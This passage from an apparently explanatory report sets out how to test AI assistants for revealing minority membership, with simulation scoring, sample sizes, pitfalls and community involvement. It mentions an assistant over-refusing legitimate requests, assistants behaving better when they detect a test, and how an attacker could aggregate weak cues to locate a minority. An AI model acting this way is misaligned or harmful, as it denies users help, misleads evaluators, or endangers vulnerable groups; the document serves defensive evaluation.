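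The requests used to measure over-refusal should include many that members of minorities actually make, such as help with a scholarship for Scheduled Castes. Without this measure, an unhelpful assistant can score well. When Yang and colleagues gave their model no conversation history, it never revealed the sensitive fact, because it didn't have it, but it also declined all or part of 53.1% of the requests.

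### A measure for the whole town

An assistant can do well on all four measures and still reveal where a minority lives. To test for this, developers could simulate the invented town as 20 neighbourhoods of 5,000 people, with all 2,000 members of the minority in one of them. Each resident uses the assistant to write a message. Another model or some other observer sees only the messages and the neighbourhood each came from, then estimates the minority's share of every neighbourhood.

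Someone who knew only the town average would guess 2% everywhere. The test can score how much the observer improves on this:

score = 1 − (observer's average squared error ÷ average squared error of guessing 2%)

A score of 0 means that the messages helped the observer no more than knowing the town average, and 1 means that the observer found every neighbourhood's exact share. Guessing the town average of 2% is wrong by 38 percentage points in the minority's neighbourhood and by 2 points in the other 19, for an average squared error of (38² + 19 × 2²) ÷ 20 = 76. Without squaring, an observer who guessed 0% everywhere would score 0.47 without reading any messages, because that guess is exactly right for 19 of the 20 neighbourhoods.

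Suppose the assistant never names a religion, but 6% of members' messages contain a hint such as "home before sunset", and about 1% of other people's messages contain a similar phrase by coincidence. The assistant looks fairly safe for any one user because a member's message is only five percentage points more likely to contain the hint. In the town, 120 members and 980 other residents send messages with the hint, so a recipient who took it as proof of membership would be wrong 89% of the time.

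The observer can nevertheless find the minority. Its neighbourhood produces about 150 messages with the hint (3%), while each of the others produces about 50 (1%). The earlier formula for recovering a neighbourhood's share from imperfect labels gives:

(0.03 − 0.01) ÷ (0.06 − 0.01) = 0.40

To use this formula, the observer needs to know the 6% and 1% rates. An attacker could estimate them by opening accounts for invented members and non-members and counting the hints in their messages. The number of hints in each neighbourhood will also vary by chance. If the observer replaces negative estimates with zero, its average squared error will be about 5, which gives a score of about 0.93.

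A smaller simulation could miss much of this. With 500 residents from each neighbourhood instead of 5,000, chance variation would reduce the score to about 0.3. But about nine times in ten, the minority's neighbourhood would still have the most hints, which may be enough for an attacker. Testers should therefore also record how often the observer picks the right neighbourhood.

As a control, testers can remove the group cues from everyone's conversations and run the test again. The observer should then score about zero. A clearly higher score would mean the observer was relying on something other than the assistant's handling of the cues, such as the street names in the messages.

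If a group is spread evenly across the town, the observer could instead use messages that carry the senders' names to list likely members. Testers could then report the list's recall and precision.

### How many conversations are needed

Suppose an assistant refuses 20% of harmless requests from majority users and 25% of the same requests from a minority. To detect this difference reliably, testers need enough conversations that chance is unlikely to hide it. They usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, and a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of conversations needed for each group is:

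(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The required number of conversations rises steeply as the difference shrinks, and telling 20% from 21% would take about 25,600 per group. Larger relative differences require far fewer. If hints appear in 6% of members' messages and 1% of others', about 210 conversations per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. A developer who doesn't have the resources to simulate the whole town could measure these two rates and calculate what an observer would learn.

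Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the assistant treats the groups equally. If it refused 20% of requests from one group and 21% from the other, with 1,090 conversations each, the true difference could plausibly be from about −2.4 to 4.4 percentage points. Testers should publish this range along with the pass or fail result.

These calculations assume that every conversation is independent. Ten invented users with 109 conversations each would give 1,090 conversations, but each user's conversations share the same name, habits and memory. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of conversations per user and ρ (rho) measures how alike one user's results are. Even with a low ρ of 0.05, the 1,090 conversations would be equivalent to only about 170 independent ones. Adding invented users therefore helps more than adding conversations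 per user.

Pairing reduces the number of conversations needed, because both users in a pair make the same request, so differences between requests cancel out. If the assistant refuses only the minority user in 10% of pairs and only the majority user in 5%, about 470 pairs are enough. That is 940 conversations, compared with 2,180 for two unpaired groups. Yang and colleagues use a paired test of this kind, which counts only the pairs with different outcomes.

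Testing several minorities takes more data. If testers made nine independent comparisons at the 5% level, they would have a 37% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the significance level by nine corrects for this but raises the number of conversations needed in each unpaired group from 1,090 to about 1,800. Reporting only one average for all minorities would require less data, but it could hide very poor treatment of the smallest.

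### What can make the results misleading

Invented users may be stereotypes. If every Muslim in the test prays five times a day and asks for halal food, an assistant can pass by learning to leave out those two details, while still revealing that people are Muslim through their surnames or words for relatives. The test should include members of the group who don't practise their religion, and people outside the group who share some of the cues, such as vegetarians. *QuasiLeak-Bench* does something similar by adding two to four misleading details to each message.

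Real conversations would be more convincing, but suitable examples are hard to find. *QuasiLeak-Bench* searched 700 public documents for sets of weak cues that matched recorded facts about the writer. It found 104 candidates, but only 20 passed its quality check without further review. SynthPAI's invented users post less often than real Reddit users and write much shorter comments, according to *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), so a test based on them could understate how much cues accumulate.

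The models used as recipients and judges may miss local cues. In Jarin and colleagues' audit, the judge agreed with human annotators 99% of the time, but it had the correct answer and only had to check whether the response revealed it. Recognising an unfamiliar hint is much harder. In Dasanaike's test, Gemini was much better than DeepSeek at recognising Druze names, so an assistant could seem to protect the Druze much better with DeepSeek as the recipient than with Gemini. A majority vote among several models won't help if most of them miss the same cue, so people who know the region should check a sample of replies, especially those from which no model guessed anything.

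An assistant may also behave better when it detects a test. Jarin and colleagues gave their users rare combinations of attributes so that a correct answer was unlikely to be a lucky guess, but such combinations might also make a user look invented. Their tests did run on the assistants' ordinary websites, where a test is harder to distinguish from normal use. Testers can check for this effect by making the same request in an obviously artificial prompt and in a long, untidy conversation modelled on real ones. If the assistant reveals more in the conversation, its score on the artificial prompt overstates how well it protects the group.

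Fine-tuning a model after the test can undo a good result. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a model fine-tuned to be helpful mentioned an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A business that fine-tunes an assistant should therefore repeat the test on its own version.

Publishing the test could expose the group. A file listing hundreds of cues to a caste or clan, with a measure of how revealing each one is, would help someone build a classifier. In *QuasiLeak-Bench*, a small model trained on the benchmark's examples became better at finding revealing sets of cues than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested without such training. Such a model could help people check messages before sending them, but an attacker could train one in the same way. Developers could also train their assistants to avoid only the listed cues.

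Testers can publish their method, sample sizes and scores while an independent body keeps the cues secret and runs the test for developers. The testers should regularly replace some of the cues. Secrecy would make the results harder for outsiders to check, so the independent body could let a few researchers inspect the full test if they agree not to copy it. A public version could use an invented religion whose customs appear only in the test. This version would show whether an assistant passes on combinations of cues, but not how the assistant handles what it learned about real groups during training.

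### How affected communities could take part

Members of a community know cues that outside researchers would miss, and they can say which disclosures would endanger them. CIMemories had GPT-5 imitate three types of people from well-known privacy surveys to decide what a message should include. Mireshghallah and colleagues kept only the labels on which all three agreed. This avoids scoring a model on disputed cases, but those cases matter to minorities. Some Muslim workers may want an assistant to explain to their manager why they need Friday afternoon off, while others would never want the reason mentioned. A test could use such disagreements to check whether the assistant asks the user first.

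Community members could also help choose the limits for the four measures. A tighter limit on inference usually makes help less personal, and people in a peaceful town may accept more risk than Rohingya refugees in Delhi. Community members could judge whether a refusal is sensible or patronising, and play the recipient in cases that depend on local knowledge.

Official spokespeople can't represent every member, so testers should also recruit women, people who have left the religion and others a committee may overlook. Testers should pay everyone for their time and publish the participants' disagreements instead of a single community verdict.

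Taking part is also risky, because a list of paid advisers from a threatened minority identifies them as members. A trusted local organisation could recruit and pay them without giving their names to the developer, then delete its own records when the work is finished. Participants should see the cues before anyone else and be able to remove any they consider too dangerous to write down.
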